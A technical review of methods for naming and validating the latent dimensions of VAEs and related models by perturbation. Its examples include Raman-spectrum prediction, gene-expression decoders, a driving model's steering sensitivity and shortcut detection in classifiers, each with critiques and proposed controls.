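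A table of variances also omits the direction of each change. In the earlier example of two lamps lighting a wall, one dimension brightens both halves, and the other brightens the left half while darkening the right. Both halves vary equally along either dimension, so the table would show the same pattern for "brightness" as for "balance", though fainter. The fourth wine dimension has the same problem. If sugar falls as alcohol rises, the dimension might follow how far the wine has fermented, which would be a more specific name than "flavour". Also recording the average signed change would help settle this.

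For images, the columns of the table are pixels, which have no useful names. Lang and colleagues displayed the variances as heat maps, which a person still had to interpret. On CelebA, they interpreted dimensions as encoding sex, hair, skin tone and lighting, head direction, and background. A heat map shows only where the picture changes, so a bright patch around the hair could reflect hair colour, hairstyle or sex.

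### Names for spectra and gene activity

*Pic2Spec* (Premachandran, Bhuyan and Tadesse, 2026) applies perturbations to a VAE that predicts a cell's Raman spectrum from an ordinary microscope image. A Raman spectrum records how molecules scatter laser light at different frequencies, and its peaks give information about the cell's chemistry. The VAE has 100 latent dimensions and two decoders, one for the image and one for the spectrum.

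They shifted each dimension by one standard deviation of its codes across the test set and measured two effects. The "intensity" effect is the average change in the length of the spectrum, treated as a list of 573 numbers. The "composition" effect is the average change in

ρ = intensity at one peak, near 1020 cm⁻¹ / total intensity.

Multiplying a spectrum by a constant changes its length but not ρ. Most dimensions had composition effects of about 0.005 to 0.015, and a few reached 0.02 to 0.035. Premachandran and colleagues conclude that the model separates overall intensity from chemical composition.

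The intensity measure doesn't support this conclusion well, because they had scaled every measured spectrum to the same total area. Overall intensity could then differ only because they randomly rescaled spectra by up to 10% when enlarging the dataset, which had nothing to do with the cells. The length of a spectrum can still change when its area is fixed, because it depends on the spectrum's shape. For instance, (1, 1, 1, 1) and (2, 2, 0, 0) have the same total, but their lengths are 2 and 2.83. An apparent change in intensity may therefore be a change in how sharply the spectrum peaks. The largest effect was also only about 0.00008, less than half a percent of the length of any spectrum scaled this way.

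The composition scores also have a problem. A change of 0.02 in one value's share of the total is implausibly large, because the average share across 573 values is about 0.0017. The published scores may instead use the ratio between two peaks, as the main text seems to describe.

A similar pattern appeared in a plain encoder–decoder with no KL penalty and no noise in its latent code, so the pattern is weak evidence that VAE training gave the dimensions separate meanings.

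Premachandran and colleagues then compared one composition-sensitive dimension with cell shape. They divided cells into groups with low and high values of that dimension and measured them in the microscope images. The median area fell from about 1,200–1,300 pixels in the low group to 1,000–1,100 in the high group, and the aspect ratio fell from about 1.2–1.5 to 0.4–0.6. Brightness and sharpness changed less.

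This supports a link between the dimension and some aspect of cell shape, but the aspect ratios are puzzling because the paper's methods define aspect ratio as the longer axis divided by the shorter, which can't be below 1. If the figures are instead width divided by height in the image, the dimension may partly encode which way a cell points. The comparison also uses the encoder's own input images, so it tests whether the encoder responds to shape but doesn't independently test whether the decoder's change to the spectrum corresponds to a real chemical difference.

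In single-cell biology, the decoder often outputs gene expression, or how active each gene is. DRVI, a VAE described by Moinfar and Theis in 2024, decodes a traversal of each dimension into gene expression. Biologists can then check whether the genes that change most are known markers of cell types or processes. DRVI's decoder processes the dimensions separately before combining their contributions, so it is better suited than an ordinary decoder to perturbing one dimension at a time.

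Marker genes from earlier experiments can provide independent support for a dimension's name. But biologists have published so many gene lists that a partial match with one is easy to find, so a fair test would check whether random sets of equally active genes match just as closely. Agreement with cell-type labels is even weaker evidence if researchers assigned those labels from the same expression data that trained the model.

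### When the right name isn't on the list

Any automatic method can choose only from the features it is given. Suppose software measures only the first output number in the three-dimension example, and the second column changes slightly from (0, 2, 0) to (0.2, 2, 0). All of dimension 2's measured effect is now on the first number, so a table of shares would list that feature at 100%, even though it accounts for only 1% of the squared output change.

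The same thing can happen with images. If a dimension controls a shadow and the list contains size, position and brightness, the software will probably label the dimension "brightness". The Pic2Spec composition measure can also miss changes in composition. If one peak away from 1020 cm⁻¹ rises and another falls by the same amount, ρ doesn't change, so the dimension seems to have no effect on composition.

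A list can also cover the right information but divide it into different properties than the model does. Duan, Matthey and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Model Selection for Variational Disentangled Representation Learning*, give the example of colour, which people can describe by hue and saturation or by amounts of red, green and blue. If the list contained only red, green and blue, a dimension that encodes hue alone would seem to mix several properties. Scores based on known factors have the same weakness, because they treat one description as correct.

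One safeguard is to measure how much of the output change the named feature explains. For the tilted column, a result of 1% would show that the name is wrong. With images, the experimenter can train a model to predict the difference image from the measured features and see how much remains unexplained. Software should also be able to return "none of these" when much of the change is unexplained. Listing every output, as in the wine table, avoids missing individual features but can still miss a relationship between them.

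### Repeating the perturbation on many inputs

A name based on one example may describe only that example. Lang and colleagues interpreted four dimensions of their digit model as variation between 3 and 2, 1 and 3, 7 and 3, and 0 and 1. Their example traversals start from a 3, which appears in three of the four descriptions. Starting from an 8 might have suggested other pairs of digits, or a more general property such as whether the strokes form closed loops.

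To test a name, an experimenter can choose inputs at random before looking at any results, apply the same shift to each, and report how often the named change occurs. Choosing the inputs beforehand matters because a large dataset will usually contain a few convincing examples of almost anything. If the dimension affects only some inputs, the name should include that condition, as in "style of glasses, for faces with glasses" for a mixed dimension.

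### Checking retrained models

Researchers can cherry-pick models just as they can cherry-pick images. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) argues that finding one hyperparameter setting and random seed with a good score shows only that a good model exists, and doesn't help anyone find one without labels.

Duan and colleagues propose using agreement between retrained models instead. Their method, unsupervised disentanglement ranking (UDR), relies on Rolínek and colleagues' theory, which predicts that well-disentangled VAEs trained on the same data will learn the same axes, up to order and sign. Entangled models are likely to differ from one another.

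UDR trains several models that differ only in their random seeds and compares them in pairs. For each pair, it builds a matrix R of similarities between the dimensions of one model and those of the other, ignoring signs. The score is an average, over the informative rows and columns, of

(largest entry)² / sum of entries.

The score for a pair of runs is close to 1 if every dimension has one strong match and no others. A model's final score is the median over its pairs. Two runs that find the same two dimensions in a different order score 1. If the second run rotates those dimensions by 45 degrees and they have equal variance, all four similarities are about 0.71 and the score drops to about 0.35. Runs are likely to disagree in this way if the two decoder columns have equal length.

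Duan and colleagues tested UDR on 5,400 models from six types of VAE. Its rankings had an average correlation of 0.54 with rankings from scores that use the true factors, or 0.60 when they also compared models across different settings. The scores that use the true factors had an average correlation of 0.67 with one another, so UDR did nearly as well without labels. In one test, UDR had a correlation of 0.51 with an established score when it used five comparisons per model, and 0.61 when it used 45.

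UDR doesn't penalise a model for leaving out factors, and it assumes that each factor has an order and fits in one dimension, which excludes angles. It also scores the whole model rather than individual dimensions. To test one dimension's name, the experimenter can find that dimension's best match in each retrained model, traverse the match, and ask someone who doesn't know the original name to name it.

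Checking for agreement across runs catches names that depend on an accident of training, but it can't show that a name is correct. Every run on the two-lamp data would produce one dimension for brightness and one for balance, instead of one for each lamp.

### Including controls

People who expect every row of images to have a meaning may find one where there is none. Passive dimensions are a simple control, because perturbing them should not change the image, and so people should not name them. The CelebA results of Lang and colleagues include one such dimension, whose heat map is completely dark. The control works only because all the heat maps use the same scale. If each map had its own scale, tiny numerical differences in a passive dimension could look like a pattern.

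Random directions are a harder control. They change several dimensions at once, so they show how nameable a change can look when it doesn't follow a single axis. In the three-dimension example, a step of length 1 in a random direction changes the output by an average squared distance of 34.7, compared with 4 for a step in dimension 2, so a large change is not evidence that an axis has its own meaning.

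Changes along random directions can also look consistent. In this example, 96% of the total squared change across many random directions is in the first output number, so the name "controls the first number" would fit many of them nearly as well as it fits dimension 1. Dimension 2 is much easier to distinguish from random directions, because changing it leaves the first number unchanged.

The experimenter can mix traversals of active dimensions with traversals of passive dimensions and random directions, then ask people to name each one without telling them which kind it is. The random directions should use only active dimensions, with step sizes that change the output about as much as the traversals of single active dimensions do. If people name the random directions as readily as the active dimensions, and agree on the names as often, the original names are weak evidence of what the axes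 encode.

The same caution applies to automatic methods. Pic2Spec has 100 dimensions, and Premachandran and colleagues report four measurements of the cells, so there are 400 possible comparisons. If no dimension were related to the cells, about 20 comparisons would still pass a 5% significance test by chance. A result for one "representative" dimension is therefore hard to judge without the results for the others.

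### Predicting effects on new inputs

A useful name should let someone predict what a perturbation will do before they see the result. "Face style" is too vague for this because it could describe almost any change to a face after the fact. "Raising this dimension turns the head to the left" predicts a specific change, so a perturbation could show that it is wrong.

To test a full set of names, the experimenter can give a second person only the names and the direction of each change. That person looks at pairs of images from inputs not used in the naming and decides which dimension was shifted in each pair. With ten dimensions, a guesser would be right 10% of the time, and would get six or more out of 20 pairs right only about 1% of the time. The results for individual dimensions would show which names work and which ones people confuse.

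The new inputs must be independent of one another. Premachandran and colleagues had 270 test examples of bacteria, but these appear to be six altered copies of each of 45 cells. They kept copies of the same cell out of the training data, which avoids one serious error. But anyone testing a name on these examples should count them as 45 cases, because six versions of one cell aren't six independent tests of the name.

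The same test works for automatic names. If software names a dimension "size", the experimenter can predict whether size will increase or decrease for new inputs, and roughly by how much, then compare the predictions with measurements of the decoded images. If other features also change substantially, the name might be true but incomplete, as when a dimension changes both size and brightness.

### Using a measurement the model never saw

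A name can pass all the tests so far if it describes the model's output accurately but misidentifies the real property behind it. Suppose brighter cells in a dataset happen to contain more protein. A dimension that changes brightness might pass every test under the name "protein content" if the people and software involved estimate protein from the same images. Only a separate measurement of protein could reveal the mistake.

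Premachandran and colleagues had a measurement of this kind, because some of their bacteria produced a green fluorescent protein. They used the fluorescence to label the cells but didn't give it to the model. A classifier told the two groups apart with 86% to 88% accuracy from the generated spectra, compared with 98% from real spectra and about 68% from the microscope images. This is good evidence that the generated spectra contain information about the real cells. But the test used whole spectra, so it doesn't support a name for any single dimension.

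The same data could test a dimension's name more directly. If someone named a dimension after this protein, the dimension's posterior mean should differ between fluorescent and non-fluorescent cells that the model had not seen. Shifting the dimension should also change the generated spectrum in the way that real spectra differ between the two groups. The first result would support the name for the encoder, and the second for the decoder.

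## Perturbing dimensions that feed a decision: a driving model and a search for shortcuts

A dimension can have an accurate name and still make no difference to what a system does with the code. In *Exploring Latent Pathways*, Bairouk, Maras and colleagues (2024) tested how single dimensions affect the steering decisions of a driving model. They also built a tool called automatic latent perturbation to label each dimension. The steering test is much more convincing than the labels.

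### The driving model

The VAE compresses a camera image of 78 by 200 pixels into 32 latent dimensions. These feed both the decoder and a neural circuit policy, a small recurrent network whose 19 neurons produce a steering command. All the parts train together on five hours of recorded driving. The loss is a weighted sum of the squared reconstruction error (weight 0.1), the KL penalty (0.001), and the squared steering error (0.066). The steering term gives more weight to sharper turns.

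On held-out segments of the recordings, the VAE model's mean squared steering error was 4.67, compared with 3.22 for a model with the same controller but an ordinary convolutional network in place of the VAE. These averages are weak evidence of a difference because errors varied widely between segments, with standard deviations of nearly 4 for both models. But when Makiyeh, Bastourous and colleagues (2024), from the same group, retrained both models for a follow-up paper, *Optical Flow Matters*, the VAE model had a higher error on each of the ten segments.

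The higher error may be avoidable, although Bairouk and colleagues present it as a trade-off for a more interpretable model. When Makiyeh and colleagues added optical flow, the apparent motion between consecutive frames, the errors fell to 1.82 with the VAE and 1.64 without it. Both studies compare the model with a human driver one moment at a time, so they don't show whether small errors would build up on a real road.

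### From a shifted code to a label

The labelling algorithm runs as follows for each dimension j:

1. Encode an image to get its code and posterior standard deviations.
2. Shift dimension j up by two posterior standard deviations and decode. Do the same for a downward shift.
3. Subtract the second decoded image from the first.
4. Divide the difference by its largest value.
5. Keep the pixels above the 90th percentile and group neighbouring ones into regions.
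6. Find the class of each pixel, such as road or car, with the segmentation model DeepLabV3+.
7. Give each region one vote for its most common class, and count the votes.

In the paper's text, the last step instead assigns the classes that cover the most selected pixels. The two rules can give different results. The top tenth of an image is 1,560 pixels. If 1,500 of them form a single region on the road and the other 60 form three small regions on cars, counting pixels gives "road" and counting votes gives "car".

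Bairouk and colleagues show examples in which the selected pixels follow road edges or the outlines of vehicles, but they don't test the labels. The following objections are this report's own, based on the published algorithm.

One aim of the tool was to make uninformative dimensions easier to detect, but steps 4 and 5 hide them. In the three-dimension example, the difference between the upward and downward shifts is 3.98 for dimension 1 and 3.58 for dimension 2. If the third column had a length of 0.01 instead of 0, the difference for dimension 3 would be 0.04. Step 4 rescales all three differences so that the largest value in each is 1. A passive dimension in an image model would also get a label, because step 5 would still select about a tenth of the pixels. Reporting the size of the difference before rescaling would solve this problem.

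The differences are probably tiny even for active dimensions, because a posterior-sized step is about as large as the noise the decoder learned to absorb. With the published weights, the formula of Nakagawa and colleagues gives the difference image a total length of at most about 0.28. This assumes pixel values between 0 and 1, a loss that works as printed, and training that reached its optimum. Even if the whole change were confined to a tenth of the pixels, each of their colour values would change by about 0.004, or one level on the usual 256-level scale.

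Common classes also have an advantage. Makiyeh and colleagues explain that the images leave out the sky and the front of the car, so road probably fills much of the frame. If it fills 60%, then about 60% of randomly selected pixels will be road. A fairer measure would divide each class's share of the selected pixels by its share of the whole image. A dimension whose selected pixels are 60% road would then score 1 for road, the score expected by chance, while one whose selected pixels are 10% car, in an image that is 2% car, would score 5 for cars.

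Finally, step 5 keeps only the pixels that become brighter when the dimension increases and ignores those that become darker, however large the change. The sign of a latent dimension is arbitrary, so step 5 could select different parts of the same image for two equivalent models, and the same dimension could get two different labels. Taking the absolute difference first would prevent this.

Some outputs can be measured directly, without segmentation classes. *Evaluating Physical Consistency and Plausibility in Generative Scenario Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a test for models that generate driving scenarios. The test shifts one latent dimension at a time and records the change in each physical parameter, divided by that parameter's normal spread. A dimension with no effect scores close to zero.

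### From a shifted code to a change in steering

For the steering test, the two shifted codes and the original code go straight to the steering network. Call the three predicted commands ŷ⁺, ŷ⁻ and ŷ⁰. The impact score of dimension j is

Iⱼ = ( |ŷ⁻ − ŷ⁰| + |ŷ⁺ − ŷ⁰| + |ŷ⁺ − ŷ⁻| ) / 3.

The three gaps between any three numbers add up to twice the distance from the lowest to the highest. The impact score is therefore two-thirds of the range of the predictions. If the upward shift raises the steering command by 1 and the downward shift lowers it by 1, the score is 1.33. If both shifts raise it by 1, a V-shaped response, the score is 0.67, even though each shift changes the command by the same amount as in the first case. Reporting the two signed changes would distinguish these cases.

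Bairouk and colleagues call the perturbed outputs "steering error predictions", but the formula doesn't include the driver's actual steering. A high score therefore shows only that the prediction changed, and it may have moved closer to the correct command.

They did measure errors in a separate analysis of 1,000 images. They shifted each dimension up or down, compared the predicted steering with the driver's, and found a wide range of errors for every dimension. Much of this range may not come from the shifts, because some images are hard to steer from even without a perturbation. Subtracting each image's original error would show how much error the perturbation added.

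In the tenth of cases with the largest prediction errors, impact scores ranged from 0.1 to 2.5, and the scores for dimension 2 varied most. In the tenth with the smallest errors, scores stayed between 0 and 0.5. A score of 2.5 means that the three predictions spanned 3.75, a large change for a model with a typical test error of about 2.2 (the square root of 4.67).

Bairouk and colleagues suggest that dimension 2 may reflect critical features such as unexpected obstacles, and that high scores identify the dimensions that affect prediction errors. One of at least two other explanations is that bends are harder for the model than straight roads. Suppose that the commands, the errors and the response to any shift are all ten times as large on sharp bends as on straight roads. The worst-predicted tenth of images would then consist mostly of bends and have high impact scores in every dimension,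 even if no dimension was responsible for the errors. Comparing images with similar true steering commands would test this.

The step size could also explain the pattern. Each shift is two posterior standard deviations for that image, so it is longer when the encoder's estimate is less certain. If σⱼ rises from 0.1 to 0.3 on an unusual image, the score triples even though the steering network is no more sensitive to the code. Using the same step for every image would rule this out.

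Makiyeh and colleagues did use a fixed step of 0.3, but for a different comparison. In the worst-predicted tenth of one segment, the model with optical flow had higher impact scores than the model without it. They suggested that the model with optical flow might be better at recognising unfamiliar situations, whereas the original study had treated low scores as a sign of robustness. If both high and low scores can be read as good, the score can't show which model is better. Neither study used data known to be unfamiliar to test whether high scores reflect recognition of unfamiliar situations.

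To show that dimension 2 causes errors, an experimenter would have to correct its value and see the errors fall. Trying several shifts and keeping the best one would prove little, because if a dimension affects steering, some shift will usually bring the prediction closer to the right answer. The corrected value has to come from another source, such as the video frames just before and after. Replacing the values of other dimensions in the same way would show whether the effect is specific to dimension 2.

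Despite these objections, the steering network does respond to dimension 2, since shifting it changes the predicted steering, sometimes by a lot. Because the steps are posterior-sized, the command depends on distinctions the encoder can't reliably make, which training should discourage. With the published weights, and under the same assumptions as before, the balance between the steering error and the KL penalty would limit the average score of a steady response to about 0.23, roughly a tenth of the highest observed score. Bairouk and colleagues propose using the score to choose examples for further labelling and training. This seems reasonable and doesn't require knowing what caused the errors, but they haven't tested it.

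The label may not explain the impact score, because the steering network reads the code directly and can respond to information that the decoder hardly uses. Since steering errors also train the encoder, a dimension could even strongly affect steering while barely changing the image. The tool would then label one of the most important dimensions from rescaled noise. To check, the experimenter could encode the two shifted images again and pass their codes to the steering network. If the steering changes about as much as it did with the shifted codes, the change in the image is enough to explain the effect.

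### Searching a dataset for shortcuts

Sometimes the aim is to find shortcuts, which are features that predict the label in a particular dataset but are irrelevant to the task, such as the background in a photograph of a bird. *Shortcut Detection with Variational Autoencoders* (Müller, Roschmann and colleagues, 2023) uses a β-VAE to look for them before anyone deploys a classifier.

They encode the whole dataset and rank the latent dimensions by how well each one predicts the label. One ranking scores each dimension by the largest distance between any two classes' distributions of codes. For the other, they train a linear classifier on the codes and sum the absolute weights attached to each dimension. They then traverse the top dimensions from the smallest to the largest code in the dataset, and a person decides whether each one shows a legitimate feature or a shortcut. The person can also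 look at the real images with the most extreme codes.

The table gives the rank of the dimension that encoded the shortcut in each of six datasets.

| Dataset | What the label describes | Shortcut | Rank by class distance | Rank by classifier weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASVspoof | real or fake speech | silence at the start | 2 of 32 | 2 of 32 |
| CelebA | hair colour | gender | 3 of 32 | 3 of 32 |
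| Colored MNIST | handwritten digits | colour | 1 of 32 | 1 of 32 |
| COVID-19 | chest X-rays with or without COVID-19 | patient's position | 1 of 32 | 2 of 32 |
| Lemon Quality | good, bad or no lemon | zoom level | 1 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Waterbirds | water bird or land bird | background | 2 of 32 | 3 of 32 |

The lemon result is the most impressive because, as far as Müller and colleagues know, no one had noticed that shortcut before. Across 2,533 photographs, one dimension encoded how close the camera was, and bad lemons tended to be photographed closer than good ones. The lemon changed size in the traversal, and the real photographs at the two extremes differed in the same way, so both the decoder and the encoder support interpreting the dimension as camera distance.

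The other five shortcuts were already known or added deliberately, so the researchers knew what they were looking for. Müller and colleagues conclude that a person need only review the top three dimensions, but they based that rule on the same six datasets. They also didn't include a dataset without a shortcut, which would have shown how often people see one that isn't there.

A person has to judge whether a dimension is a shortcut, because statistics alone can't distinguish a shortcut from a good feature. Brown patches and zoom level may both predict lemon quality, but only the patches are part of the fruit. The judgement is harder if a dimension is entangled. In the X-ray traversal, the appearance of the lungs can change along with the patient's position, so the dimension mixes a valid sign of disease with a shortcut.

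### Why a predictive dimension may go unused

These rankings describe the dataset as the VAE encodes it. The linear classifier behind the second ranking is used for measurement, and a deployed classifier may use quite different features. Suppose zoom level and brown patches have a correlation of 0.9, and a classifier uses only the patches. Zoom level will predict the label well, but changing it without changing the patches won't affect the classifier's output.

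In the lemon study, Müller and colleagues trained a separate convolutional network as a classifier and made heat maps of the image areas behind its strongest features. These areas were brown patches for bad lemons, which are a legitimate feature, but mostly background for good lemons, which would fit the zoom shortcut because distant shots contain more background. The network may therefore have used zoom more for good lemons than for bad ones, but no one changed the zoom level and measured the effect on its predictions.

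Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) give a clearer example in *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*. They trained sound classifiers on data in which every clip of one class also contained a second sound, absent from the other classes. They tested each classifier on clips with and without that sound, and scored it by averaging the recall for the target class and the recall for all other clips.

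| Target class and accompanying sound | Recall with the sound | Recall without it |
|---|---|---|
| Applause, laughter | 0.943 | 0.868 |
| Bird, wind | 0.889 | 0.713 |
| Car, male speech | 0.897 | 0.767 |
| Liquid, female speech | 0.847 | 0.579 |
| Dog, clock | 0.791 | 0.797 |

The classifiers learned four of the five shortcuts. The clock predicted the "dog" label perfectly in training, so a search based on correlation would have flagged it along with the other four sounds, but removing the clock made no significant difference. With about 50 test clips per class, a small effect could have gone unnoticed, but the clock clearly mattered much less than its correlation with the label would suggest.

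The search can also miss a shortcut. A classifier might rely on a small text marker in the corner of an X-ray, but the marker covers so few pixels that a VAE could leave it out of its code, and then no dimension would reveal the shortcut.

Pal, Varshney and Rai (2025), in *Shortcut Invariance*, build on the correlation approach but remove the human judge. Their method, SITAR, assumes that shortcuts correlate more strongly with the label than legitimate features do. During training, it adds noise to each latent dimension in proportion to that correlation and penalises the classifier if the noise changes its output. In a test with coloured digits, colour matched the label in every training image, and this relationship was reversed in the test images. An ordinary classifier scored 0% and SITAR scored 70%. Adding equal noise to every dimension didn't help, so the improvement depended on targeting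 the right dimensions.

This test suits the assumption very well, because the experimenters had randomly flipped a quarter of the labels before assigning colours, so a digit's shape could predict its label only 75% of the time. When colour carried no information, SITAR scored 69% on ordinary test images and the standard classifier scored 74%, presumably because the noise now affected useful features. SITAR also failed when β was too low to separate colour from shape. On Waterbirds, where the background is hard to isolate in a few dimensions, SITAR's accuracy for the worst-performing group was 31%, only slightly better than the standard classifier's 24%.

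### Starting from the trained system

To find out what a particular classifier uses, it makes more sense to start with that classifier. *ShortcutProbe* (2025) freezes a trained classifier, searches for its shortcuts, and then retrains it to rely on them less.

Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, combine this approach with perturbation. Instead of a VAE, they use the code of a large pretrained image model, a dictionary of directions in that code, and a separately trained image generator as the decoder. They first fit a simple model of the classifier's output to find directions the classifier might use. They then move an image's code along one direction as far as the values found in real data, decode it, and run the actual classifier on the new image. A direction gets a point if the decision flips and encoding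 the new image confirms that the code moved the intended way.

They applied this to a classifier that distinguishes freight cars from passenger cars on railways. The most active direction in the dictionary represented trains in general, so it did not help explain the decision. One of the directions that did flip decisions had been automatically named "tracks", but the images before and after perturbation showed that it represented a central view down a receding track. Retraining the classifier to ignore this direction raised its average accuracy across groups from 96.4% to 97.2%.

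The check on the new image is fairly weak, though. It requires the chosen direction to change with the right sign, which would happen about half the time by chance, and it doesn't require the other directions to stay the same, so something else in the image could have caused the flip. Reporting the whole latent response would help rule this out.

Recent driving studies have mostly moved from VAEs to sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a network's internal activity as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. *Driving the Wrong Way* (2026) applies one to the layer just before a driving model scores its possible paths, so that each feature links directly to the choice. *From Representational Complementarity to Dual Systems* (2026) instead trains new driving policies on different subsets of features. Adding features that only one of two image encoders provided raised the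 driving score from 83.0 to between 86.1 and 87.5. Like the retrained decoders of Rout and colleagues, the new policies mainly show what information the features contain, and the paper doesn't claim to have identified causes.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) come closest to supplying the controls missing from the VAE study. Their driving model receives a camera image, the car's past motion and a route instruction such as "turn left". They combined 9,000 images with different instructions and past motions, and found that the image accounted for 14% of the variation in the features alone and another 19% in combination with the other inputs. The remaining two-thirds didn't depend on the image. A feature that changes the steering may therefore represent the instruction rather than anything on the road.

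To isolate the effect of the images, the researchers edited details such as a traffic light, kept the other inputs fixed, and recorded which features changed. They also shifted single features and found steady changes in the car's sideways position, the curvature of its path and its braking. Together, these tests can link a visible change to a feature and that feature to a driving decision, without using a decoder to interpret the feature. However, they tested each feature on the scenes where it was most active, so its effect in ordinary driving could be much smaller.
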